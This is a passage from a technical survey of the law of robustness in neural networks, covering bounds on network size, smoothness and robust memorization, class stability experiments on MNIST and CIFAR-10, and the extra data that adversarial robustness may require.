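Wu, Huang and Zhang, in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved two bounds that hold for any inputs in a bounded region. One does not depend on the number of parameters. If $n$ points lie in a region of fixed size in $d$ dimensions, many of them have a neighbor within about $n^{-1/d}$. Noise gives some of these neighbors different labels, so every function that fits them has a slope of order $n^{1/d}$ somewhere. For a million examples, $n^{1/d}$ is 1,000 in two dimensions, about 4 in ten, and 1.01 in a thousand, so the bound is useless in high dimensions.

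Their other bound has the form $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/p}$, again for weights of moderate size. They also showed that fitting the labels to $\varepsilon$ below the noise level takes at least about $n\varepsilon^2$ parameters, whether or not the model is smooth. So $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/p}$ is at most about 1, up to logarithms, for any model that can fit the data this well. For arbitrary inputs in high dimensions, neither bound implies that fitting the data smoothly takes more parameters than just fitting it.

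### Inputs with heavier tails

Between isoperimetry and no assumption lie the log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm. They include Gaussians, uniform distributions on convex bodies, and products of Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Peter studied the law under a weaker condition that suits them, called exponential concentration:

$$\Pr\big[|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big]\le 2\exp\Big(-\frac{\sqrt d\,t}{\sqrt c\,L}\Big).$$

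In 1,000 dimensions with $c=1$, a function with slope 1 can differ from its mean by more than 0.2 on at most four inputs in a billion under isoperimetry. Under exponential concentration, it can do so on up to 0.4% of inputs.

The counting argument behind the law shows what this costs. Under isoperimetry, a fixed function with slope $L$ fits coin-flip labels with a chance of about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. Under exponential concentration, the chance may be as large as $e^{-n\sqrt d/L}$. A class of about $e^p$ functions is likely to contain a fit only if $p$ is at least of the order of the exponent, which gives

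$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad L\gtrsim\frac{n\sqrt d}{p}.$$

The two bounds agree when $p$ is about $n$, and the gap between them widens as $p$ grows. Bubeck and Sellke had already noted that their method gives the weaker kind of bound for such inputs.

Peter proved that the full law holds as long as $Q\le61n$, where $Q$ is the number of parameters times a logarithm, plus a small term for the probability of failure. It holds in this range because an average of many variables with exponential tails behaves like a Gaussian unless it is very far from its mean. Whether any function in the class fits depends on moderate deviations when the class has few functions, and on rare, extreme ones when it has many. Since the logarithm is at least 3.8, the condition allows at most about 16 parameters per example.

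For any number of parameters, Peter's guarantee is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{64}\sqrt{\frac dc}\;\frac{n}{n+Q}.$$

Once $Q$ is much larger than $n$, this bound falls in proportion to $1/Q$, whereas the original law falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt Q$. To keep the slope constant, the original law requires about $nd$ parameters, but the weaker guarantee requires only about $n\sqrt d$. For 100,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, and without constants and logarithms, the requirements are:

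| Inputs | Guaranteed slope | Parameters required for constant slope |
|---|---|---|
| isoperimetric | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ | $nd$ = 100 million |
| exponentially concentrated, $p$ well above $n$ | $n\sqrt d/p$ | $n\sqrt d\approx$ 3.2 million |
| any in a bounded region | $\sqrt{n/p}$ | $n$ = 100,000 |

A lower requirement does not mean that $n\sqrt d$ parameters are enough. But Peter gives an example in which the guarantee is right up to a constant factor, so the loss is not only due to the proof. The inputs have independent Laplace coordinates, and the class has one candidate function for each of exponentially many coordinates. The heavy tails make it likely that one of these coordinates lines up with the labels by chance.

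This example requires $Q$ to exceed $2^{28}n$, or about 268 million times the sample size. Its dimension grows exponentially with $Q$, and for the smallest sample the theorem allows, the dimension has more than a trillion digits. Because $\sqrt d$ is so large, the functions in the example are also extremely steep. The example therefore has no bearing on functions of constant slope in ordinary dimensions. Peter leaves open whether a similar loss occurs when the dimension is only polynomial in $n$ and $Q$, and whether the full law holds for $Q$ between $61n$ and $2^{28}n$.

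A theorem of Klartag implies that the constant $c$ is at most of order $\log d$ for log-concave inputs of the usual scale. In October 2026, Bizeul and colleagues announced a proof of the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture about such distributions. Peter shows that the logarithm can be dropped from this bound if their theorem holds.

### From scores to labels

The law applies to functions that fit labels in squared error, which fixes the scale of their outputs, but a classifier's scores can be rescaled without changing its labels or its robustness. Suppose a score function fits coin-flip labels of $+1$ and $-1$ exactly, with a slope of 32. Dividing the scores by 1,000 reduces the slope to 0.032. The smaller scores have a squared error of 0.998, barely below the noise level of 1, so the law barely constrains their slope.

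Das, Batra and Srivastava's version of the law for Bregman losses, such as cross-entropy, still concerns the slope of a real-valued function. The average distance to a different label, which von Berg and colleagues use instead and call class stability, is

$$S(f)=\mathbb E\big[\inf\{\|x-z\|_2: f(z)\ne f(x)\}\big].$$

In the two-squares example, the classifier with thin stripes has a class stability of about 0.025, and the one without stripes has 1.5. Rescaling the scores changes neither number.

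Their law applies to isoperimetric inputs and to a finite class of $N$ classifiers, where $N$ is at least $e^n$. Let $R^*$ be the lowest standard loss that any classifier in the class achieves. Then with high probability, every classifier whose share of errors on the training set is at most $R^*-\varepsilon$ obeys at least one of two bounds,

$$S(f)<3K\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log N}{\varepsilon^2\,nd}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad S(f)^2<\frac{8c\,\log(6K/\varepsilon)}{d},$$

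where $K$ is a constant. The theorem also requires that the input region be connected and that the set of inputs with label $+1$ include its boundary.

For a network with $p$ weights of 32 bits each, $\log N$ is at most about $22p$. A classifier with about $n$ parameters that fits the noise therefore has a class stability of order at most $1/\sqrt d$. Constant stability requires on the order of $nd$ parameters, as in the original law.

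This result closes one gap in the original law, which bounds only the steepest slope anywhere. Class stability is an average over ordinary inputs, so a small classifier that fits the noise must have decision boundaries near many of those inputs. The theorem still doesn't cover classifiers that ignore the noise, because it applies only if the training error is below $R^*$.

The constants are again a problem. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, an exact fit has $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1. Even if $K$ were 1, the first bound on $S(f)$ would then be about $30\sqrt{c\log N/(nd)}$. For inputs of length about 1 and $c=1$, this bound is informative only when $\log N$ is below about $nd/900$.

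When the weights are real numbers, the class is infinite and the usual rounding argument fails. The scores $0.001\tanh(x)$ and $-0.001\tanh(x)$ are nearly the same function, but they give opposite labels to almost every input. Von Berg and colleagues therefore require scores to stay away from zero on average, and they bound the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant instead of the class stability. This ratio is never larger than the class stability. A small network that fits the noise must have a low ratio, but a low ratio does not imply that the network's boundaries are close to the inputs.

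### Class stability in trained networks

Von Berg and colleagues also measured how stability changes with width in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories. They used fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units each, and convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024 on CIFAR-10. They trained each network without an adversary until it classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly. They excluded the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network of width 128 because it did not reach that accuracy in 400 passes through the data.

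To estimate the distance from each test image to the nearest different label, they ran several $\ell_2$ attacks and recorded the length of the shortest successful change. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time within a length of 2. When none succeeded, they recorded the distance as 2. This mostly affected the largest models and understates their stability.

For the eight-layer CIFAR-10 networks, both class stability and the average score divided by the Lipschitz constant rose with width and then leveled off. Test accuracy followed the same pattern and stayed around 50%. The weight norms did not track accuracy similarly. Class stability also grew with size in the convolutional networks and in MNIST networks whose units output only 0 or 1.

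An eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 grows from about 1.2 million to 36 million parameters as its width increases from 256 to 2,048. The training set has 50,000 images of 3,072 pixel values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million if we count every pixel value as a dimension. All of these networks have fewer parameters than that. Over this range, the square root of the number of parameters, $p$, grows by a factor of about 5, and so does the law's limit on stability.

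The experiment is consistent with the law but is a weak test of it. The law only sets an upper limit on stability, so ordinary training could produce fragile networks at every width without violating it. It predicts neither the rise in stability nor the plateau. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that stability levels off because increasing it further would reduce accuracy. The networks' test accuracy is 50%, far below that of the best possible classifier, so this explanation has to refer to the best accuracy that fully connected networks can achieve.

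Another experiment used four-layer networks trained on 784-dimensional Gaussian inputs labeled by a linear rule, so a linear classifier would have been enough. Every network reached 99% training accuracy. With a small variance, stability rose with width and leveled off, as it had on images. With a larger variance, and so a larger isoperimetry constant, stability fluctuated as width increased and eventually fell in the widest networks.

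### Smoothness without a trade-off

The trade-off between size and smoothness also depends on the measure of smoothness. For a two-layer ReLU network $\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$, the Barron norm is roughly the total size of its weights, $\sum_j|a_j|\,\|w_j\|$. This norm bounds the Lipschitz constant from above, since each neuron adds at most $|a_j|\,\|w_j\|$ to the slope. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues showed that a network can be nearly optimal in both size and Barron norm (*Network size and size of the weights in memorization with two-layers neural networks*, 2020). Bubeck and Sellke cite this as an exception to the pattern of their law.

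Extra neurons can lower the Barron norm only slightly here. Suppose a network fits random $\pm1$ labels at $n$ points on the unit sphere. Multiplying each output by its label and summing gives $n$. Because the labels are random, a single neuron with $|a_j|\,\|w_j\|=1$ can contribute at most about $\sqrt n$ to this sum, whatever its direction. The Barron norm must therefore be at least about $\sqrt n$, however many neurons the network has. Networks with about $n/d$ neurons, the fewest that can fit the labels, already come close to this lower bound.

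The network with one narrow cap per example has nearly the smallest possible Lipschitz constant, but its Barron norm is far from minimal. For 10,000 examples, the Lipschitz constant is 10 and the Barron norm is 100,000, about a thousand times the minimum. The norm is large because it adds up all the caps, even though they never overlap.

The absence of a trade-off does little to help anyone who wants a small robust network. A Barron norm of 100 guarantees only that the slope is at most 100. With 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, a network of ten neurons can have nearly the smallest possible Barron norm and still, by the two-layer law, be much steeper than the network of caps.

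### Large models that stay steep

Having enough parameters for a smooth fit does not ensure that training finds one. Shmalo trained two-layer ReLU networks on 192 random points in 24 dimensions with coin-flip labels, and penalized large weights to encourage a low slope. As the width grew from 24 to 384 neurons, the lower limit on the slope, $\sqrt{n/m}$, fell from 2.8 to 0.7, but the largest slope found in the trained networks fell only from 5.5 to 4.75. Smoother networks may exist at these widths, since the penalty was only a stand-in for the slope and training stopped short of the true minimum.

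Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the universal law of robustness*, proved a stronger result for random-feature models, which fix a random first layer and train only the output weights. These models remain non-robust however many features they have, even far beyond $nd$. Neural tangent models, which use different features, become robust once they have more than about $nd$ parameters, the number the law requires, if their activation is even (takes the same value at $z$ and $-z$). In both results, a model is robust if a change that is small relative to the input's length has little effect on the output.

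One can see how the type of model might matter more than its size by considering the limit of infinitely many features. For random inputs $x_i$ on the unit sphere, the fit with the smallest output weights then has the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,h(x_i\cdot x),$$

where the function $h$ depends only on the kind of features. Adding more features brings the model closer to this function, so if the function is steep, a larger model will be steep too.

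Take 1,000 examples in 100,000 dimensions with coin-flip labels, and scale $h$ so that $h(1)=1$. The inputs are nearly orthogonal, so each $\alpha_i$ is close to the label $y_i$. The gradient of $f$ is

$$\nabla f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,h'(x_i\cdot x)\,x_i .$$

For random features with a tanh activation, $h'(0)$ is about 0.93, so the gradient is close to $0.93\sum_i y_ix_i$, which has length $0.93\sqrt{1000}\approx29$. A step of only about 0.034 from a training example with score 1 brings the score to zero.

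For a tangent model with an even activation, $h$ is also even, so $h'(0)=0$. Near zero, $h'(x_i\cdot x)$ is proportional to $x_i\cdot x$, which is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. The other 999 examples together therefore add only about a constant times $\sqrt{n/d}=0.1$ to the gradient. Only the tangent model is smooth, although both models fit the same labels and can have any number of parameters.

Extra parameters do not always help under adversarial training either. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, analyzed random-feature regression in which the number of examples, the input dimension and the number of features grow in proportion. They derived an exact formula for the error on adversarially perturbed new inputs after adversarial training, and found that a high ratio of features to examples can increase this error. Their result concerns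 error on new inputs, whereas the law of robustness concerns the slope of a function that fits its training data too closely.

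## How large a network must be when the classes are well separated

The law of robustness applies only to networks that fit noise, so it places no limit on a network trained on correct labels. Another argument assumes only that inputs with different labels lie some distance apart, which guarantees that a robust classifier exists. To be robust, a network must label a whole ball around each input correctly. This takes a moderate number of parameters if only the training inputs matter, but the number can be exponential in the dimension if new inputs matter too.

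### Memorizing points

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that a ReLU network can memorize any $N$ labeled points with $\sqrt N$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, if no two points lie extremely close together. No construction can use far fewer parameters, because a network with $P$ parameters has a VC dimension of at most about $P^2$.

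A million points then take about a thousand weights, but each weight needs about a thousand bits of precision, because a million arbitrary labels contain a million bits of information. With ordinary 32-bit weights, a network needs at least 31,250 weights.

The saving also depends on depth. For inputs of fixed dimension, *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) shows that width times depth must be about $\sqrt N$, again up to logarithmic factors. A network of constant depth therefore still has about $N$ parameters. These results rest on explicit constructions, and the paper leaves open whether gradient descent can find such small networks.

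### Memorizing balls

Robust memorization means giving every point within the perturbation radius $r$ of a training point the same label as that training point. Let $2h$ be the smallest distance between two training points with different labels. The radius must be less than $h$, or the balls of radius $r$ around two such points would touch. Rescaling all the inputs doesn't change how large the network has to be, so $r$ and $h$ matter only through their ratio $\rho=r/h$, which lies between 0 and 1.

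Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, showed that about $Nd$ parameters are enough when $\rho$ is below 1/2. Their network has one part for each training point labelled $+1$. Each part uses about $d$ parameters to measure the distance from the input to its training point, then converts that distance into a number that is above 3/4 inside the ball around that point and below $1/(2N)$ inside every ball labelled $-1$. The sum of these numbers is then above 3/4 in a positive ball and below 1/2 in a negative one, so a single threshold separates them.

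Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved a lower bound in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. If a class of functions can robustly memorize every set of $n$ points more than $2r$ apart, its VC dimension is at least $nd/2$, whereas a class that only memorizes the points can have a VC dimension of about $n\log n$. The proof starts with a tiny cluster of $d$ points with arbitrary labels. A hyperplane separates the positive points from the negative ones. If the cluster is small enough, a ball of radius $r$ on one side of the hyperplane can contain all the positive points, and a ball of the same radius on the other side can contain all the negative ones. A function that robustly memorizes the centers of the two balls therefore labels all $d$ points as required. Each cluster uses two centers, so $n$ training points are enough for $n/2$ clusters at once.

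Because the VC dimension is at most about $P^2$, Li and colleagues concluded that robust memorization takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{Nd}$ parameters.

### How the requirement grows with the radius

The cluster argument needs balls that almost touch. *The Cost of Robustness* extends it to smaller radii and obtains

$$P\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{N}{1-\rho^2}}\qquad\text{for }\rho\le\sqrt{1-1/d}.$$

The case $\rho=0.9$ shows how the proof works. Suppose the first five unit vectors, $e_1$ to $e_5$, have arbitrary signs $y_1,\dots,y_5$ as labels. One training point, labeled $+1$, is at $(y_1,\dots,y_5,0,\dots,0)$, and another, labeled $-1$, is at the opposite point. They lie $2\sqrt5$ apart, so $h=\sqrt5$ and the radius is $0.9\sqrt5\approx2.01$. Each unit vector is at distance 2 from the training point that has its label, so it falls inside that point's ball. Changing the five signs only moves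 the two training points, so a network that can robustly memorize any two points can label the five vectors in all 32 ways. In general, each pair of training points lets the network label about $1/(1-\rho^2)$ unit vectors in every possible way.

This bound grows slowly with the radius. It is 1.15 times the bound for ordinary memorization at $\rho=0.5$, 2.3 times at $\rho=0.9$ and 7.1 times at $\rho=0.99$. In 1,000 dimensions, it reaches $\sqrt{Nd}$ only at $\rho=0.9995$. Li and colleagues' two bounds therefore apply at very different radii. Where their construction works, this argument shows almost no increase in the network size needed for robustness.

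The same paper gives a second, often larger, lower bound based on the width of the first layer. Its dataset consists of the $d$ unit vectors, which share one label, and the origin, which has the other. The output of a first layer with $m$ units depends on only $m$ directions of the input, so changes in the remaining $d-m$ directions don't affect it. At least one of the unit vectors always lies within $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the space of these changes. An adversary who can move both this vector and the origin by $r=\rho/2$ can offset a difference of up to $\rho$ between them. If $\rho$ exceeds $\sqrt{m/d}$, the adversary can therefore make both inputs produce the same first-layer output. To prevent this, the first layer needs at least $\rho^2d$ units and, since each unit has $d$ weights, at least $\rho^2d^2$ weights.

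This result concerns a single dataset with a single labeling, unlike a VC bound, and on this dataset robustness requires a wider network than accuracy does. A linear classifier with $d+1$ parameters is accurate, since it can check whether the coordinates sum to more than 1/2, but it is robust only to changes shorter than $1/(2\sqrt d)$.

But most of the $\rho^2d^2$ weights can be zero. A network with one ReLU unit per coordinate, each activating when its coordinate exceeds 1/2, is robust for every $\rho$ below 1. It has about $3d$ nonzero parameters, three times as many as the linear classifier. *The Cost of Robustness* counts zero weights as parameters, as is usual for fully connected networks, whereas Li and colleagues count only nonzero weights.

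### Networks that are large enough

The constructions in *The Cost of Robustness* start by projecting the inputs onto $m$ dimensions. A suitable projection shrinks the gaps between training points to about $\sqrt{m/d}$ times their original size and leaves the radius of the balls unchanged. The balls stay apart as long as $\rho$ is at most $\tfrac25\sqrt{m/d}$.

For small $\rho$, about $\log N$ dimensions are enough. The network divides this small space into grid cells, numbers them, and memorizes a label for each number with Vardi and colleagues' method. If every ball fits inside a cell, this takes no more parameters than ordinary memorization. For larger $\rho$, the projection needs on the order of $\rho^2d$ dimensions, which makes the layers wide. Up to logarithms, and leaving out $d$ parameters for the input layer, the results are:

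| Ratio $\rho$ | Parameters that are enough |
|---|---|
| up to $1/(5N\sqrt d)$ | $\sqrt N$ |
| from $1/(5N\sqrt d)$ to $1/(5\sqrt d)$ | $N d^{1/4}\rho^{1/2}$, with a small error |
| above $1/(5\sqrt d)$ | $N d^2\rho^4$ |

In the middle range, some balls cross the boundaries between cells, where a ReLU network has to change its output gradually and gives wrong answers in a thin band. The paper measures the error as the share of a ball in which the network is wrong, which is its loss under random noise. This error is small, but an adversary can look for the band, much like the thin stripes in the two-squares example. Units that switch abruptly from 0 to 1 remove the error. With ReLU units alone, the best bound against an adversary in this range is about $N$ parameters, which *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) proves by construction.

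Take a million training points in 1,000 dimensions, and drop constants and logarithms. Ordinary memorization needs about 2,000 parameters, half of them to read the input. Robust memorization needs the following:

| Ratio $\rho$ | At least about | Enough |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 2,000 | 57,000 for random noise, 1 million for an adversary |
| 0.1 | 12,000 | 100 million |
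| 0.5 | 252,000 | 63 billion |
| 0.9 | 813,000 | 660 billion |

At a billionth of the largest possible radius, a robust network need not be larger than a merely accurate one. At half the largest radius, it must be at least 126 times as large, but the upper bound is 250,000 times the lower one, and the true size could be anywhere in between. Li and colleagues' construction has about a billion nonzero weights for ratios just below 0.5, which suggests that many of the 63 billion weights are zero.

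Egosi and colleagues also showed that very narrow networks cannot be robust at a fixed radius. With width $k$ smaller than $d$, some datasets allow a ratio of at most about $N^{-2/k}$, so $k$ has to grow with $\log N$. The constructions that memorize points with $\sqrt N$ parameters have constant width (12 in Vardi and colleagues' case), so they must become fragile as $N$ grows. However, the constant in this bound is so large that, for width 12, the bound excludes nothing until there are about $10^{22}$ training points.

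### Robust on the training set but not beyond it

Robust memorization protects only inputs near the training points. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) shows that an accurate but fragile network can achieve it with about $Nd$ additional parameters. These override the network's answer inside a ball around each of the $N$ training points. The resulting network has low standard loss and no adversarial loss on the training set, but its adversarial loss on new inputs remains high.

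A classifier with low adversarial loss on new inputs has to be right in a ball around almost every input that might occur. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of all possible inputs with the labels $+1$ and $-1$, and suppose that they lie at least $2h$ apart. Li and colleagues consider the function

$$f^*(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,B)-\mathrm{dist}(x,A)}{\mathrm{dist}(x,A)+\mathrm{dist}(x,B)} .$$

The function $f^*$ equals $+1$ on $A$ and $-1$ on $B$, and its sign indicates which class is nearer. A change shorter than $h$ leaves an input nearer to its own class, so the adversarial loss of $f^*$ is zero. The Lipschitz constant of $f^*$ is at most $1/h$. A smooth and perfectly robust classifier therefore always exists for separated classes. The only possible obstacle is that a network of reasonable size may be unable to represent it, since computing the distance to a class requires information about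 where all of the class lies.

If the inputs fill a unit cube, Li and colleagues' general construction approximates $f^*$ with about $((1-c)h)^{-d}$ parameters, which is enough for robustness at radius $ch$. They also proved that some separated classes require a network of size about $(2h)^{-d/2}$, by placing points on a grid with spacing $2h$ and labeling them arbitrarily. But even an accurate network has to be that large on such classes, so the result doesn't show that robustness requires a larger network than accuracy does. Showing that would take a task that has a small accurate classifier.

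### A linearly separable task with no small robust network

Li and colleagues' main theorem concerns tasks on which a linear classifier makes no mistakes. In the $\ell_\infty$ version, let $K$ be $1/(2h)$ rounded down. The first $d-1$ coordinates of an input form a position on a grid with $K$ values per coordinate, so there are $K^{d-1}$ positions. A function $\varphi$ assigns $+1$ or $-1$ to each position $z$. The input and its label are

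$$x=\big(z,\ \tfrac12+r\,\varphi(z)\big),\qquad y=\varphi(z).$$

A linear classifier only has to check whether the last coordinate exceeds 1/2. An adversary with radius $r$ can set that coordinate to 1/2, and the label then depends on the grid position alone. Different grid positions lie at least $2h$ apart, so a robust classifier exists for any radius below $h$.

In two dimensions, the inputs form a row of $K$ points, some slightly above a horizontal line and some slightly below it. The line separates the classes, but a robust boundary has to swing up or down between neighboring points with different labels. In $d$ dimensions there are $K^{d-1}$ places where it may have to swing.

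The structure matches Nakkiran's task with a hidden hard function, but Li and colleagues measure hardness by VC dimension instead of circuit size. Write $n=K^{d-1}$, and suppose that for every $\varphi$ some network with at most $M$ parameters had an adversarial loss of at most 10%, with all grid positions equally likely. The proof shows that $M$ must be enormous:

1. A single architecture with $M-1$ hidden layers of $M$ units can imitate any of these networks. It has on the order of $M^3$ parameters.
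2. The adversary can move each input to the midpoint $(z,\tfrac12)$. For every $\varphi$, some setting of the architecture's weights must therefore label at least 90% of the $n$ midpoints correctly.
3. If it labeled all of them correctly for every $\varphi$, it could produce all $2^n$ labelings, and its VC dimension would be at least $n$. With 90%, a counting argument still gives at least $n/20$.
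4. An architecture with $M^3$ parameters has a VC dimension of at most about $M^6$, so $M$ is at least on the order of $n^{1/6}=K^{(d-1)/6}$.

The counting in the third step looks at sets of $n/2$ midpoints. For each of the $2^n$ functions $\varphi$, the architecture correctly labels at least $\binom{0.9n}{n/2}$ such sets. A set together with its labels can come from at most $2^{n/2}$ different functions, which are free to vary on the other half of the midpoints. Dividing the total among all $\binom{n}{n/2}$ sets shows that the architecture can label one of them in at least

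$$2^{n/2}\binom{0.9n}{n/2}\Big/\binom{n}{n/2}\ \ge\ 1.6^{\,n/2}$$

ways. A class with VC dimension $D$ can label $v$ points in at most $(ev/D)^D$ ways, so for $v=n/2$ a value of $D$ below $n/20$ would allow too few.

For 100 coordinates and $h=0.1$, the theorem requires on the order of $5^{99/6}$, or about 300 billion, parameters. For color images with 3,072 pixel values and $h=8/255$, it requires more than $10^{600}$. The theorem covers any kind of model whose VC dimension is at most a fixed power of its parameter count, including networks with sigmoid units. It excludes unusual models such as the one-parameter classifiers based on $\sin(\theta x)$.

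The bound does not shrink with the radius $r$, although in the memorization results, robustness at very small radii does not require a larger network. The difference arises because those results compare robust memorization with memorizing arbitrary labels, which already requires a large network. In this task, the linear classifier avoids memorization by using a shortcut, which the construction makes just weak enough for the adversary to erase.

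### The worst labeling and simpler ones

The theorem proves that there is a $\varphi$ for which every small network fails, but it doesn't identify one. Nearly all choices of $\varphi$ have this property, by the same kind of counting argument that shows most Boolean functions are hard, but simple choices need not have it.

In the example with 100 coordinates and $h=0.1$, each grid coordinate has five values. If $\varphi$ is $+1$ when the first coordinate has one of its two highest values and $-1$ otherwise, a linear classifier that uses only the first coordinate is robust for every radius below 0.1. If $\varphi$ instead alternates like the squares of a chessboard, the label changes at every step along any coordinate, and the robust boundary swings as often as possible, around $5^{99}$ grid positions. But a network with about 1,200 ReLU units can round each coordinate to its grid value, add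 up the results and check whether the sum is odd or even. A complicated boundary therefore doesn't require a large network if it follows a simple rule.

When $\varphi$ follows no rule, the training labels don't help predict the label at a new position once the adversary has erased the last coordinate, as with Degwekar and colleagues' pseudorandom function. Besides a large network, a learner would therefore need a number of examples comparable to $K^{d-1}$, and a larger network would not reduce that number. If real images resembled this task, robust classification would require infeasible amounts of data and infeasibly large models.

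### Inputs on a low-dimensional surface

Photographs don't fill the space of possible pixel values, and many researchers believe that they lie near a surface of much lower dimension $k$. Li and colleagues cite work that compressed the 784 pixels of MNIST digits to about ten numbers. For separated classes on a $k$-dimensional surface that meets certain regularity conditions, they proved that a robust network needs at most about

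$$\Big(\frac{\sqrt d}{(1-c)h}\Big)^{\tilde k},\qquad \tilde k\text{ of order }k\log d,$$

parameters at radius $ch$. The exponent now depends mainly on $k$. However, this result covers only adversaries who keep the changed input on the surface. An adversary who can adjust pixels freely will usually leave it.

Their lower bound for such surfaces is also exponential in $k$. On any surface whose curvature satisfies a certain condition, some pair of separated classes requires at least about

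$$\Big(2h\sqrt{d/k}\Big)^{-k/2}$$

parameters. This formula is informative only when $2h\sqrt{d/k}$ is below 1. For MNIST, with $d=784$ and $k=10$, that means $h$ below 0.056. The usual perturbation radius for MNIST is 0.3, and $h$ has to be larger still, so the bound gives nothing. For color images with 3,072 pixel values and $h=8/255$, it gives about 900 parameters if $k$ is 30 and about $10^{23}$ if $k$ is 100. Whether the bound matters therefore depends heavily on a dimension that is hard to measure.

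The same lower bound applies to networks that only need to be accurate on the worst pair of classes, because the proof labels widely spaced points on the surface arbitrarily and never uses the adversary. To show that robustness requires a larger network than accuracy does, one would again have to add a faint shortcut.

### What images would have to be like

Measurements support separation for common image datasets. Separation guarantees that $f^*$ exists but does not determine how large a network must be to represent it. Li and colleagues conjecture that existing networks have low robust accuracy because of their limited expressive power, not because of the training algorithms. They also caution that real data may have structure beyond separation that makes robust classification easier.

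The exponential bound would apply to photographs only if they had a shortcut that an adversary could erase, as in Nakkiran's tasks. The remaining features would also have to divide the images into an immense number of separate regions, with labels that follow no rule a small network can compute. No large share of these regions could be rare, because a network that handles only the common ones would already have low adversarial loss. The theorem therefore assumes that every region has at least a fixed fraction of the probability it would have if all were equally likely.

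A network may have to be large even if the number of regions is not exponential. A fixed architecture that can handle $R$ regions with arbitrary labels needs on the order of $\sqrt R$ parameters, by the VC argument. Ruling out an architecture with 36 million parameters would therefore take more than $10^{15}$ regions, far more than the number of images in any training set. With 32-bit weights, a network of this size can handle at most about a billion regions, because it has to store one bit for each.

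A large gap between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones is not evidence of so many regions, because Li and Li proved that adversarial training can produce such a gap on a very simple task. Each input consists of several patches. One contains a fixed pattern whose sign gives the label, and the others contain random noise that does not overlap with the pattern. The adversary may weaken the pattern but not reverse its sign. A two-layer convolutional network trained by gradient descent learns the pattern only partly and memorizes the noise in its training examples. Its adversarial loss is almost zero on the training set but at least about 50% on new inputs. A linear classifier that measures the pattern in every patch and adds up the results is perfectly robust, and the trained network is large enough to represent an equally robust classifier.

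## The case that data and training methods are the main limit

On the patch task that Li and Li analyzed, a network large enough to be robust is still fragile after adversarial training, or training on inputs perturbed to raise the loss as much as possible. Some researchers think that networks of ordinary size can likewise represent robust image classifiers, and that we fail to obtain them because we have too few training examples or train in the wrong way.

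### More examples for a classifier of the same size

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can require more data without requiring a more complex classifier. In their main task, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

$$x=y\,\theta+s\,g,$$

where $\theta$ is a fixed vector of $d$ coordinates with typical size 1, $g$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $s$ is of order $d^{1/4}$.

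Suppose $d=10{,}000$ and $s=6$. A learner who has seen one example $(x,y)$ can use $yx$ as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but the weak signals in all 10,000 add up, so the standard loss is only about 0.3%. An adversary who may change each coordinate by 0.7 can make this classifier wrong on practically every input. The linear classifier with weights $\theta$ also has 10,000 weights, but it has almost no adversarial loss at that radius. The learner can get close enough to it for an adversarial loss of 1% by averaging $yx$ over about 35 examples.

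In general, averaging takes on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples at perturbation radius $\varepsilon$, and no learner can succeed with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$. For a fixed radius, the number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows roughly as $\sqrt d$, while one example is always enough for accuracy.

The lower bound holds for every kind of model because the adversary exploits what the learner doesn't know about $\theta$. Suppose that the coordinates of $\theta$ are themselves random draws from a standard Gaussian. After $n$ examples, the best estimate of $\theta$ is

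$$\bar z=\frac{1}{n+s^2}\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i .$$

As far as the learner can tell, new inputs labeled $+1$ are Gaussian with center $\bar z$, and those labeled $-1$ are Gaussian with center $-\bar z$ and the same spread. The adversary subtracts $\bar z$ from inputs labeled $+1$ and adds it to those labeled $-1$. Both kinds of input then have the same distribution, so no classifier, however complex, can do better than guessing.

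The adversary may do this whenever no coordinate of $\bar z$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. After one example in 10,000 dimensions, the coordinates of $\bar z$ have a typical size of 0.16, and the largest is usually a little below 0.7. Every learner with one example therefore has an average adversarial loss of at least 40% at radius 0.7. In 10,000 dimensions, the proof does not rule out that two examples are enough, so it is unclear how many of the 35 are necessary. The gap becomes substantial only in much higher dimensions.

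When the inputs are binary, a thresholding step removes the need for extra data, so the amount robustness requires depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with their Gaussian task. Their adversarially trained network fitted the training images almost perfectly, even under attack, but its accuracy on new images was about 87% without perturbations and 47% under attack. When they trained on increasingly large subsets of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, standard accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

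### The distance between image classes

A shortage of data can be the main problem only if a robust classifier exists. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked this for four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For every image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the $\ell_\infty$ norm on pixel values between 0 and 1.

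| Dataset | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Perturbation radius |
|---|---|---|---|
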